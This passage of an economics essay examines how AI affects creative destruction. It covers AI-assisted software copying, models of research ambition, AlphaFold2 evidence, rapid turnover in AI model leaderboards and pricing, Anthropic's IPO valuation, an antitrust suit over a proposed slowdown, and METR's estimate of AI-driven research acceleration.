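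Aghion and colleagues describe earlier evidence of the same trade-off. Salome Baslandze studied the spread of information technology, which helped firms learn from one another but also take one another's customers. Industries that depend heavily on knowledge from elsewhere gained from this, while more self-contained industries such as textiles lost ground to them. She found that productivity growth in the United States would have sped up much more without the loss of customers. Information technology still raised growth, but easier imitation reduced the benefit. Aghion and colleagues expect AI to have similar effects, but this is a conjecture, since copying with AI may be much faster.

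### AI-made copies of software

The clearest recent evidence of faster copying comes from software. On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev announced that it was closing. Hobbyists used the website to decompile video games, which means recreating a game's source code from the finished program.

The site's administrator, known as Encounter, says in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) that exactly reconstructing even a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years. AI models such as GPT-6 Astra now make this much faster, provided that people guide them and review the code. Encounter complained that others were using AI to finish projects the community had begun and racing to release versions of the games that barely worked. *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (VGC, 2026) also reports complaints about "bad actors" who misuse the community's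 code. *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that other groups have given up as well.

Commercial products face the same pressure. Koebler describes AI-written clones of Adobe's creative programs and Microsoft Office that mostly work, while the originals usually cost hundreds of dollars a year. Small game developers say that people regularly use AI to imitate their games without looking at the original code. Copyright protects a program's code but not what the program does, so it may not stop such clones. Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, told Koebler that software engineers expect the software subscription business to die.

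This is good evidence that copying software has become much faster, but weaker evidence that innovators are losing profits. Many of the games that hobbyists reconstruct are old and have probably already earned most of their money. Koebler gives no figures for lost sales of Office or Adobe's programs, and Nolan was reporting what engineers say rather than a measured decline.

In the model, if a copy appeared after one year on average and took the whole profit, a patent in the baseline economy would be worth less than one year's profit, instead of almost eight. Research would then be worthwhile only if λ were at least six times as high.

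But an innovator may keep many of its customers after a copy appears. If copies appeared immediately but took only 30% of the profit, about 17% of skilled labour in the baseline economy would still do research, and growth would be 0.9%. No matter how fast copying became, research would stop only if copies took more than 61% of the profit.

Software companies can keep customers even after a competitor clones their program. Businesses pay for support and security, and they need to exchange files with others who use the same program. Networks protect some firms even more. Aghion and colleagues give the examples of Facebook, Google and Booking.com, whose value depends on how many people use them or on the data they hold. A competitor could copy Booking.com's software in a week, but it would still have to sign up hotels.

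This kind of protection can also hold back innovation. A network with a strong position can charge high fees to the firms that sell through it, which gives those firms less reason to improve their products. Easy copying might then mainly hurt small developers, who have few other ways to protect their profits, while large platforms keep theirs.

Trammell also points to physical and legal limits on copying. Aghion and colleagues argue that hard-to-automate tasks could hold back an explosion in growth, but they do not consider that such tasks could also hold back the copying that would slow growth. A person may now need little more than an AI subscription to copy a program, but a company that copies a medicine needs a factory and a regulator's approval, and it usually cannot sell the copy until the patent expires.

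## AI and the choice between large and small advances

Faster replacement can change what firms research as well as how much. A firm that expects rivals to overtake it soon may prefer quick, modest improvements to ambitious projects. AI could push the firm either way, because it makes ambitious projects easier but also makes rivals faster. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Emanuele Bazzichi, Massimo Riccaboni and Fulvio Castellacci study this choice in a quality ladder model where each firm decides how large a step to attempt.

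### Combining ideas that are far apart

In their model, researchers innovate by combining existing ideas, as Thomas Edison did when he joined his light bulb to the idea of a gas distribution network. Each firm chooses the distance d between the ideas it combines. Combinations of more distant ideas succeed less often but raise productivity more when they do. As in the 1992 model, the successful firm then has a monopoly until the next innovation.

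Machines do a share β of research tasks and people do the rest. AI does a task for a fifth of a researcher's cost, so a research attempt costs 55% less when half the tasks are automated and 80% less when all of them are. Cheaper research attracts more firms, which enter until they just break even. AI also raises the chance of success, especially for distant combinations. In the simulation, full automation makes success 14% more likely at a distance of 0.2 and 95% more likely at a distance of 1.

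| Part of the model | Assumption in the main simulation |
|---|---|
| Step size | γ = 1 + d^0.6 |
| Chance of success falls with distance | in proportion to e^(−d/(1 + 2β)) |
| Opportunities that a success opens for later research | e^(0.5d) |
| Crowding | twice as many research firms produce 41% more innovations |
| Curvature α | 0.93 |
| Interest rate | 5% |

Bazzichi and colleagues chose these values to illustrate the model, not to match data.

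### What limits the distance

Write f(d) for the chance of success and H for the yearly rate at which rivals replace the monopolist. A firm chooses d to make f(d)·γ(d)/(r + H) as large as possible. At the best distance,

γ′(d)/γ(d) = −f′(d)/f(d) + H′(d)/(r + H)

where a prime means the change per unit of extra distance. The left side is the gain in quality from reaching a little further. On the right are the lower chance of success and the loss from faster replacement.

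The replacement term appears because H depends on the firm's own choice. A discovery that joins distant ideas opens more opportunities for later research, and those opportunities attract rivals. In the simulation, an extra 0.1 of distance creates about 5% more opportunities. New firms then enter until crowding brings each firm's chance of success back to where it was, which takes about 10% more firms. This raises the monopolist's replacement rate by about 10%.

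A general speed-up in rivals' research would not by itself lead firms to pursue smaller advances. It would reduce the value of a large success and a small one by the same percentage, so firms would rank their projects as before. It would affect their choice only because a large success attracts extra rivals, and faster research would make those rivals reduce its value more.

### A rise followed by a small fall

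As AI takes over more tasks, distant combinations become less likely to fail, which encourages firms to try more distant ones. Research also gets cheaper, so more firms enter and the replacement term grows. The equations give the following results with the main simulation's values. The third and fourth columns show the two terms on the right of the equation.

| Automated share, β | Distance | Lower chance of success | Faster replacement | Step size | Expected life of a monopoly | Average growth |
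|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 1.25 | 74 years | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 1.36 | 34 years | 0.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 1.37 | 24 years | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.37 | 19 years | 1.7% |

Between no automation and 80%, the penalty for a lower chance of success falls by much more than the replacement penalty rises, so firms choose greater distances. After 80%, the replacement penalty rises slightly faster than the other penalty falls, so the distance shrinks. It shrinks by only about 1%, and the step size hardly changes. AI's main effect in this economy is to make steps larger, and nearly all of the increase comes before full automation.

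Bazzichi and colleagues get a much larger reversal in a second simulation, where distant discoveries are worth more, open twice as many extra opportunities per unit of distance and lead to less crowding. The distance peaks at an automated share of about 25%, where a step raises productivity by about 22%. At full automation, a step raises it by only 7%.

### Whether distant discoveries help rivals more

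The reversal depends on the assumption that distant discoveries open more opportunities than nearby ones. Bazzichi and colleagues prove that without this assumption, more automation always increases the distance. In the main simulation, the distance would then rise from 0.14 without AI to 0.86 with full automation. At full automation, a step would add 91% to productivity instead of 37%. The assumption therefore also keeps steps small at every level of automation.

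The evidence for this assumption is mixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* gives the example of econophysics, a field that grew out of applying physics to financial markets and led to many further combinations. But it also cites a 2015 patent study by Sarah Kaplan and Keyvan Vakili, who found that patents that start new topics tend to come from searching close to existing knowledge, while broad combinations are linked to economic value. The study supports the idea that distant combinations are worth more, but not that they open more new ground.

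The new opportunities also have to threaten the innovator's own product. They always do in a model with one product, but in a real economy they may lie in another industry. For example, scientists used existing algorithms to sharpen the blurred first images from the Hubble Space Telescope, and doctors later used the same algorithms for early screening, which does not compete with the telescope. An innovator may also be the first to follow up its own discovery, and incumbents produce many of the later improvements to their products. In that case, the opportunities would be a reason to choose a more distant combination.

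How quickly rivals arrive also matters. If the number of research firms could not respond to a single discovery, for example because specialists take years to train, an extra 0.1 of distance would raise the replacement rate by 5% instead of 10%. The distance in the main simulation would then keep rising until full automation, where it would be about 0.34. The supply of human researchers does respond slowly to pay, but a company can rent more AI in a day, so this protection from rivals may weaken as β rises.

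Stronger crowding among research firms can also remove the reversal. Bazzichi and colleagues find no reversal when they assume that doubling the number of firms raises innovation by 23% instead of 41%. Estimates of this increase range from Herzer's 9% to the roughly 40% that Denicolò and Zanchettin cite. The reversal is therefore possible, but it is not a general prediction about AI and research.

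### Growth and the planner's choice

Smaller advances do not necessarily slow growth. In the main simulation, growth keeps rising up to full automation because innovations arrive more often. In the second simulation, growth peaks when the automated share is about 70% and then falls. But growth there is only 0.18% a year at its peak and 0.17% at full automation, so the second simulation is a weak basis for predicting that AI will slow growth in a real economy.

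The cost of AI also affects how large an advance firms aim for. Both simulations assume that AI always costs a fifth as much as a researcher. When Bazzichi and colleagues let AI's cost fall over time to a tenth of a researcher's, firms chose shorter distances because cheaper research brought in more rivals, but growth was faster. When they let AI's cost rise to equal a researcher's, firms chose longer distances and growth slowed.

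A planner would usually want larger steps than firms choose. Bazzichi and colleagues show that if every firm took slightly larger steps, with β and the number of research firms unchanged, welfare would rise whenever the step size is below e (about 2.72), as it is in all their simulations. One reason is the business stealing that also favours small steps in the 1992 model. Another is that firms treat the opportunities they create for rivals as a cost, while the planner treats them as a benefit.

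Even without AI, and with the number of research firms fixed, the planner in the main simulation would choose a distance of 0.88, compared with the market's 0.10. Once machines do half the tasks, the planner has no best distance, because the gain in opportunities from going further always outweighs the lower chance of success. (The paper states this condition backwards in words, but its formula is right.) No real research programme gains without limit from combining ever more unrelated ideas, so the assumption about opportunities must fail at long distances. The result is therefore more credible for small increases in distance than for large ones.

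Bazzichi and colleagues suggest protecting innovators more strongly and for longer to encourage ambitious research. In their model, this would reduce the replacement penalty. But if the protection worked by blocking later improvements, innovations would also arrive less often, and in the simulations, frequency matters more for growth than small changes in step size.

### When AI helps the people who use discoveries

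In *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (2025), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, studies AI that helps people apply knowledge. He extends a model from Carnehl and Schneider's *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021) in which research questions are points on a line. Questions close together on the line have similar answers, so people can guess an answer from questions that researchers have already answered, but their guesses get worse the farther away those questions are.

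AI in Gans's model fills gaps between known answers. If researchers know what doses of 10 mg and 50 mg of a drug do, AI can work out the effect of 30 mg, but not of 100 mg. It fills a gap perfectly if the gap is within its range and gives no help if the gap is wider. Scientists earn more when their discoveries are more useful, so they take this range into account when they choose a question.

Suppose that a discovery at a distance d beyond existing knowledge is worth d − d²/6 without AI, and d if AI can fill the gap. If research costs almost nothing, scientists without AI choose a distance of 3, and the discovery is worth 1.5. If AI can fill gaps only up to a distance of 1, a discovery within that range is worth at most 1, so scientists ignore the AI and still choose 3. If its range is 2, they choose a distance of 2, where the discovery is worth 2. If its range is 4, they choose 4. Weak AI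 therefore has no effect, moderate AI makes research less novel, and strong AI makes it more novel.

Gans calls the middle case working "to the AI". This case disappears if research is too expensive, because scientists then choose short distances even without AI. A planner who values future research would keep choosing the longer distance in part of the middle range, but would also choose the limit of the AI's range once that range is wide enough. In another version of the paper, Gans adds AI that helps scientists do the research, and finds that it encourages them to fill gaps in areas they already know.

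In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, more automation first makes research more ambitious and then less so, whereas in Gans's model better AI first makes it less ambitious and then more so. *Bridging Distant Ideas* measures AI by the share of research tasks it does, and Gans's model measures it by the size of the gap it can fill, so both patterns could occur. Gans's main model also has no rivals who replace a successful innovator.

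They also differ on growth. Gans's *Growth in AI Knowledge* (2025) finds that AI with a modest range encourages small advances, which fill in existing knowledge and so raise growth when ideas are getting harder to find. AI with a very wide range encourages exploration, which leaves many gaps in knowledge and can slow growth. In that case, a monopolist that limits access to AI could make society better off. In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, bolder research normally raises growth.

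### Papers by scientists who use AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025, using a language model to identify those that relied on AI. The model scored 0.875 when checked against expert labels, where 1 would mean that it found every such paper and flagged no others.

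Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. They also became leaders of research projects about 1.4 years earlier. But the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.6% with AI, and their engagement with one another's work fell by 22%. AI-assisted work also moved towards areas with the most data.

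The gains for individual scientists probably overstate AI's effect, because ambitious and well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt it. The narrowing is modest, and it is in how widely topics are spread across science, not in how distant the ideas in each project are. Academic scientists also do not lose a monopoly when someone else makes the next discovery. The finding therefore fits Gans's middle case, or a preference for areas with good data, better than it fits fear of replacement.

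### What AlphaFold2 changed

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers suddenly gained free access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, followed about 547,000 proteins from 2017 to 2024. Experiments had already found the shapes of about 8% of them, so AlphaFold2 added little information about those but much more about the others. After its release in 2021, the number of papers on proteins without a known shape rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers on the rest. By 2024 the difference was 35% to 40%. Papers on the newly predicted proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold2, which suggests that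 it caused the shift. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also conclude from the release that AI can redirect scientists' attention instead of narrowing it.

Hill and Stein also provide some support for the assumption that AI helps most with distant problems. One common way to find a protein's shape is to start from the known shape of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold2, researchers used this method about 40 percentage points less often for proteins that had no such match. By the end of the period the gap was below 10 points, because researchers could start from a predicted shape instead.

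Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, studied the same release but looked at new experiments instead of all papers. They compared proteins by how much of the shape AlphaFold2 predicted reliably. Proteins in the top quarter had 14% more new experimental structures than those in the bottom quarter, and 21% more follow-up structures if researchers had already studied them. The estimated effects are 41% and 64% for a protein with a completely reliable prediction compared with one with no reliable prediction.

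First structures of unstudied proteins did not increase after AlphaFold2, and those that researchers did produce were more often of proteins similar to known ones. A completely reliable prediction, compared with none, was associated with 62% fewer structures with a new overall shape and 41% more structures that showed a known protein in a new state. Part of the decline in first structures began before AlphaFold2, so the AI is not responsible for all of it.

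The two studies are compatible. Biologists who need a protein's shape to study its function can use a prediction to work on less familiar proteins. For laboratories that determine shapes, a prediction supplies part of what a first experiment would have discovered and makes follow-up experiments cheaper. AI can therefore broaden one kind of research while narrowing another that supplies it with data. Mohnen and Gans warn that this could leave later AI systems with fewer examples of unfamiliar proteins to learn from.

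### Evidence from companies

Firms matter more than universities for creative destruction, but the evidence on them is thinner. Mohnen and Gans estimate that company laboratories increased their follow-up structures by 248%, compared with 72% for academic ones. However, companies started from less than a tenth of the academic level, and the difference between the percentages is only marginally significant. Neither group increased its output of first structures. This looks like a move towards smaller advances, but easier follow-up work would be enough to explain it, even if rivals posed no threat.

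Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2021 study of drug discovery by Bowen Lou and Lynn Wu, who found that AI helped most with drugs of medium novelty, and in firms with enough expertise to reject false leads. This could mean that AI has so far helped companies move only partway towards unfamiliar problems. Hill and Stein likewise found no shift in early drug experiments towards proteins whose shapes AlphaFold2 had newly predicted. Their estimate is imprecise, and companies often keep such experiments secret. Companies also need to know more than a protein's shape before they test drugs against it, including what the protein does in a disease.

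## Competition among AI developers seen through the model

AI developers sell successive versions of a product, each better than the last, so their market resembles a quality ladder that firms climb very quickly. Independent companies test and rank every major release, which makes it possible to measure how long a lead lasts and which developer ends it.

### How long a lead lasts

One of these companies, Artificial Analysis (2026), combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a single score, the Intelligence Index. It changed many of the tests in October 2026, so earlier and later scores are not comparable, but the ranking on any one day still shows who was ahead.

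Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led in late July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overtook it on 1 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in first place. Google took the lead on 28 October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anthropic regained it by 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2, described in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, which still led on 18 November.

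That makes four changes of leader in 117 days, or one every 29 days on average. The estimate is rough, because a Poisson process with a true average anywhere from about 11 to 107 days could easily have produced the same count. But even 107 days is less than a fiftieth of the 17 years that a monopoly lasts in the baseline economy. If an innovation earned profit for only 29 days, it would be worth 29 days' profit under the formula V = π/(r + λn), compared with almost eight years' profit in the baseline economy.

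Companies stay in first place longer than models do. In two of the four changes, one Anthropic model overtook another. Unless some other model led briefly in August, Anthropic held first place for at least 96 days before Google took it. Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users at first, so many customers may never have had access to anything better than Anthropic's best model.

A developer that loses first place overall can still be the best at some tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 led the October index but came first in only three of the nine tests. Five other models led the remaining six, including one each from OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer of Kimi. The market is therefore closer to several ladders side by side than to the single ladder of the 1992 model.

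### Open-weight followers

Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. These models correspond to the copiers in the theory, since several companies can sell access to the same model and push its price down by competing. Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the earliest closed model that was as good as the best open-weight model.

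The best open-weight model was about three months behind the leading closed models on 3 December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses Artificial Analysis scores. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January on its own index of capabilities, but its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reports a longer gap in cybersecurity. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the gap at almost ten months at the end of 2024 and two to three and a half months more recently.

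The measured gap depends as much on the choice of test as on the date. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private questions or answers, the best open-weight model went from three points behind the leader to 12. The developer of that open-weight model had not yet released the weights, and the best model people could download was 26 points behind.

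If followers matched each new model after four months on average and took its whole profit, an innovation would be worth less than four months' profit. But by the time they catch up, the leaders are selling something better. The newsletter Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will win a growing share of repetitive automated work. Another issue notes that many people still pay for the most capable model, while costs fall enormously once an open model can do a given task. Followers therefore limit how long a developer can charge a high price for a particular ability, but do less to stop it charging a high price for its newest one.

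### Prices and switching

The next table gives the average cost per task on the October version of the index, with each model at its standard price and usually at its highest effort setting.

| Model | Month of release (2026) | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 57 | $6.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | September | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | September | 55 | $1.27 |
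| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October | 59 | $7.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 65 | $26.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | November | 57 | about $0.94 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | November | 61 | $6.44 |

The price of a given quality fell very fast. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra eleven weeks later at about 15% of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This comparison slightly overstates the trend because Astra was expensive. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token (a short piece of text that the model reads or writes) as for its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Measured from GPT-5.6 Sol, the cost still fell 64% by the end of September, while the score rose five points.

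The cost of using the best model rose from $10.04 a task in September to $26.54 in November. Fable 5.2 is cheaper per token than Fable 5.1 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*), but it uses so many more tokens that a task costs about twice as much.

The model predicts the same combination. When productivity rises by a baseline step of 1.3, the new version costs 1.3 times as much as the old one did, but one unit replaces 1.69 units of the old version, so the price of a given quality falls by 23%. An 85% fall corresponds to about seven such steps, far more than any industry in the baseline economy would take in eleven weeks. Cheaper computing may account for part of the fall.

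Switching between developers appears easy for at least some customers. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, a coding tool, divides work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and scores two points below Claude Opus 5.5 at half the cost. A business that buys access this way can move to another developer's model without changing its own software. Google also launched Gemini 4 Carbon at half price, which suggests that customers can be won over. But Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, so many users have no reason to move to the leading model, whereas in the basic model of creative destruction every buyer moves to the newest version at once.

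### Why developers replace their own products

AI developers often replace their own products, although the replacement effect should discourage them from doing so. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced a week-old model at the same price per token. The new model came within a point of the company's flagship at less than a quarter of the cost. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 came within two points of Claude Opus 5.5 after six days, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reports that Google replaced Gemini 4 Argon with Neon in its Gemini app after seven weeks.

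One explanation is that developers are trying to escape close rivals. A developer loses little by replacing its own product if a rival is about to replace it anyway. In the earlier comparison of incumbents and entrants, with a step of 1.2, the incumbent has the stronger motive to innovate once the chance that a rival would otherwise do so exceeds about 79%. A chance that high is plausible, since OpenAI's best model was one point behind Anthropic's in October. With a step of 1.5, however, the incumbent's gain never exceeds the entrant's, so this explanation works best if releases are frequent and each is a modest improvement.

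Another explanation is the cost of computing. Training a leading model takes more computing than most firms can pay for, so only a few companies, all of which already sell a model, can produce the next innovation. Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models. It also argues that revenue, more than technical ability, will decide whether open-weight developers keep up, because only revenue pays for the next round of investment.

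Developers may also have an advantage because they do research with their own models, including unreleased ones. In the example economy, an incumbent that innovates gets back a third of what it pays its researchers. It would break even if its research were three times as productive as an outsider's, and a much better AI system could conceivably make it that productive.

Google's recovery in 2026 is evidence against this as the main cause. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the model led by four points in February. Google then released nothing above its cheaper Flash class for more than seven months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Argon matched OpenAI's best model on 30 September, and Carbon took first place four weeks later. If better models gave their owners a growing advantage in research,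 a company that had fallen this far behind should have found it much harder to catch up. Google's enormous computing resources probably helped, so its recovery fits the explanation based on scale. The recovery also resembles the step-by-step model, in which a laggard draws level before it overtakes. However, in the simplest version of that model the leader stops doing research, and Anthropic kept going.

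Close rivalry seems to best explain why developers replace their products so soon, and the cost of computing seems to best explain why so few companies do it. Using AI for research probably speeds up all of these companies, which would shorten leads more than protect them.

### What investors expect

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and that the price rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion.

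Rearranging V = π/(r + λn) gives the yearly profit that would justify this value, π = V(r + λn). The table assumes a 7% interest rate and a constant profit that ends when the company loses its position.

| Expected life of the profits | Yearly profit needed |
|---|---|
| 29 days | $22 trillion |
| 1 year | $1.9 trillion |
| 5 years | $470 billion |
| 20 years | $210 billion |
| Forever | $120 billion |

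A profit of $22 trillion a year is well over half of US annual output, so investors are paying for a company they expect to produce many models, not for a single model. The λn that matters to them is the rate at which Anthropic might permanently lose its place among the leaders.

If three equal developers take turns leading forever, and each earns a profit only while it leads, each company's average profit is a third of the leader's. The leader would then have to earn about $370 billion a year to justify the same value. That profit is counted after the cost of developing the next AI model. The patent holder in the 1992 model has no such cost, because it never tries to innovate again.

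Growth reduces the profit needed at the start. If profit has an expected life of five years and rises by 20% a year while it lasts, only about $120 billion is needed in the first year, the same as if profit were constant and never ended. The share price may also reflect a small chance of very large profits. A one-in-ten chance of $1.2 trillion a year forever is worth as much, on average, as a certain $120 billion a year forever.

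The share price has moved too much to imply a precise forecast. Thomas Terrats, in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), reports that the shares fell below $83 within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above that price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The company's value therefore rose from about $1.5 trillion to almost $2.2 trillion. If yearly profit were a constant $200 billion, the lower value would imply an expected life of 16 years and the higher one about 45 years. Both are much longer than any lead in the rankings, so shareholders must believe that scale, customers or reputation will protect the company when a rival has the better model.

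### Concentration in chips and cloud services

Aghion worries that the leaders' position will last too long. *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点* (陈, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, summarizes the argument he made at a conference in Shanghai in September 2026. He pointed to the information technology boom, in which "superstar" firms expanded, fewer new firms entered from about 2000, and productivity growth later fell back. He warned that successful innovators can use their advantages to keep out the next ones. He also said that the upstream part of the AI supply chain, which includes chips and cloud computing, is already quite concentrated.

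Caixin's *Tech Monopolies Could Blunt AI’s Economic Gains, Warns Nobel Laureate Aghion* (2026) reports the same warning. Aghion also told Partridge, in *Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion reveals the key to GDP growth*, that the gain from AI could be much smaller if incumbents suppress innovation.

The model shows how a powerful supplier could reduce entry without blocking any competitor. Suppose the firms selling chips and cloud services can take 30% of the profit of any new developer. Research in the baseline economy would fall by about two fifths, as it does when copies take the same share. A company that owns its data centres and also develops models avoids this charge. Entry would therefore fall by more than total research, and the companies that already control the computing would do a larger share of the remaining research.

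Entry also appears vigorous. Anthropic, founded in 2021, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, overtook much larger technology companies. Five developers each came first in at least one test in October. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open-weight models, 23 of which beat every earlier open model, and the developers closest to the frontier include several young Chinese companies. Interconnects calls competition among open models brutal, but adds that only a few of them win most of the users.

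This evidence weakens the claim that the market for models is closing, but it doesn't address Aghion's point about suppliers, since dozens of developers may all depend on the same few sellers of computing power. The evidence is also early. In Aghion's account of information technology, the entry of new firms began to fall about five years before productivity growth did, and the boom looked healthy in between. A lasting decline in the number of new AI developers, or a growing share of developers' revenue going to suppliers, would be an early sign of the same pattern.

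Aghion wants governments to adapt competition policy. He has also urged the European Union to encourage new AI companies and relax its limits on state aid (Euronews, *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says*, 2026). Relaxing those limits could backfire, because governments often give aid to large national firms, and Aghion has found that protecting such firms is most harmful near the technological frontier.

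Someone who gives more weight to the evidence that new firms are entering the market would leave developers' profits alone. Developers need some monopoly profit to pay for research, and rivals and open-weight models already push prices down quickly. Both views are compatible with regulating the supply of computing, for example by requiring cloud companies to serve rival developers on the same terms as their own AI teams. The case for limiting developers' profits is much weaker while leads last a few weeks.

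### A lawsuit over slowing down

The same rivalry is at the centre of a lawsuit that chatbot subscribers filed against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

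Competitors have a strong reason to slow down together, whatever they think about safety. In the step-by-step model, two level firms that collude perfectly on price earn π between them, and so do a leader and a laggard. For the firms, all research is therefore business stealing, which moves profit from one to the other without adding to the total. If they could agree on research as well as prices, they would do none. When they collude on price but still compete in research, growth in the example is 1.5% a year. Buyers get the whole benefit of that research and would lose it if the firms agreed to stop.

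But business stealing is also why a company that sincerely wants to slow down might need an agreement. At the pace of autumn 2026, a leader that paused for a month could expect to lose its place to a rival. If its caution protected the public but lost it customers, the company would have less reason to pause than society would want. A social planner who counted the harm from unsafe AI might choose slower research than the market does, as in the earlier example where each innovation causes damage that nobody pays for. Companies could therefore ask for an agreement to slow down out of either collusion or caution, and a court cannot tell which motive they had from their public statements alone.

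The companies' behaviour gives somewhat better evidence. After the lawsuit, Google released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also released new flagships, and the price of a given quality kept falling. Companies that had agreed to hold back products would be unlikely to behave this way. The releases are weaker evidence about an agreement on future models, because the public cannot observe the training of those models. The lawsuit may also have made the companies careful to compete.

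A general exemption from antitrust law would remove the main protection against agreements that companies make for profit. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could allow companies to share information about dangers and test methods while still forbidding agreements on prices or release dates. It would not solve the problem facing a company that pauses alone. If a slower pace is in the public interest, a legal requirement on every developer would mean that caution no longer put a company at a disadvantage, and the government rather than the companies would decide how much to slow down.

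## Measured effects of AI on research and growth

Several earlier examples assumed that AI doubles research productivity, λ. In November 2026 an outside evaluator estimated a speed-up of about that size at one company, Anthropic. The evidence on other kinds of research is less complete. Most figures for the whole economy are forecasts, and the best-known ones differ by a factor of ten.

### Progress at Anthropic

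METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached this figure. Over eleven weeks, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

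The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of Anthropic's earlier progress per year.

The estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all other developers' models gives 1.4. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The tests are also close to saturated, which makes further progress harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends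 on models that only Anthropic and METR have seen.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this guess very uncertain. If the guess is right, AI has raised the pace of research at Anthropic to about 1.7 times the old trend. This estimate is the closest thing so far to a measurement of λ.

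Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Unlike the patent holders in the 1992 model, AI developers rely largely on secrecy, so the public cannot see the data and has to trust METR's reading of it.

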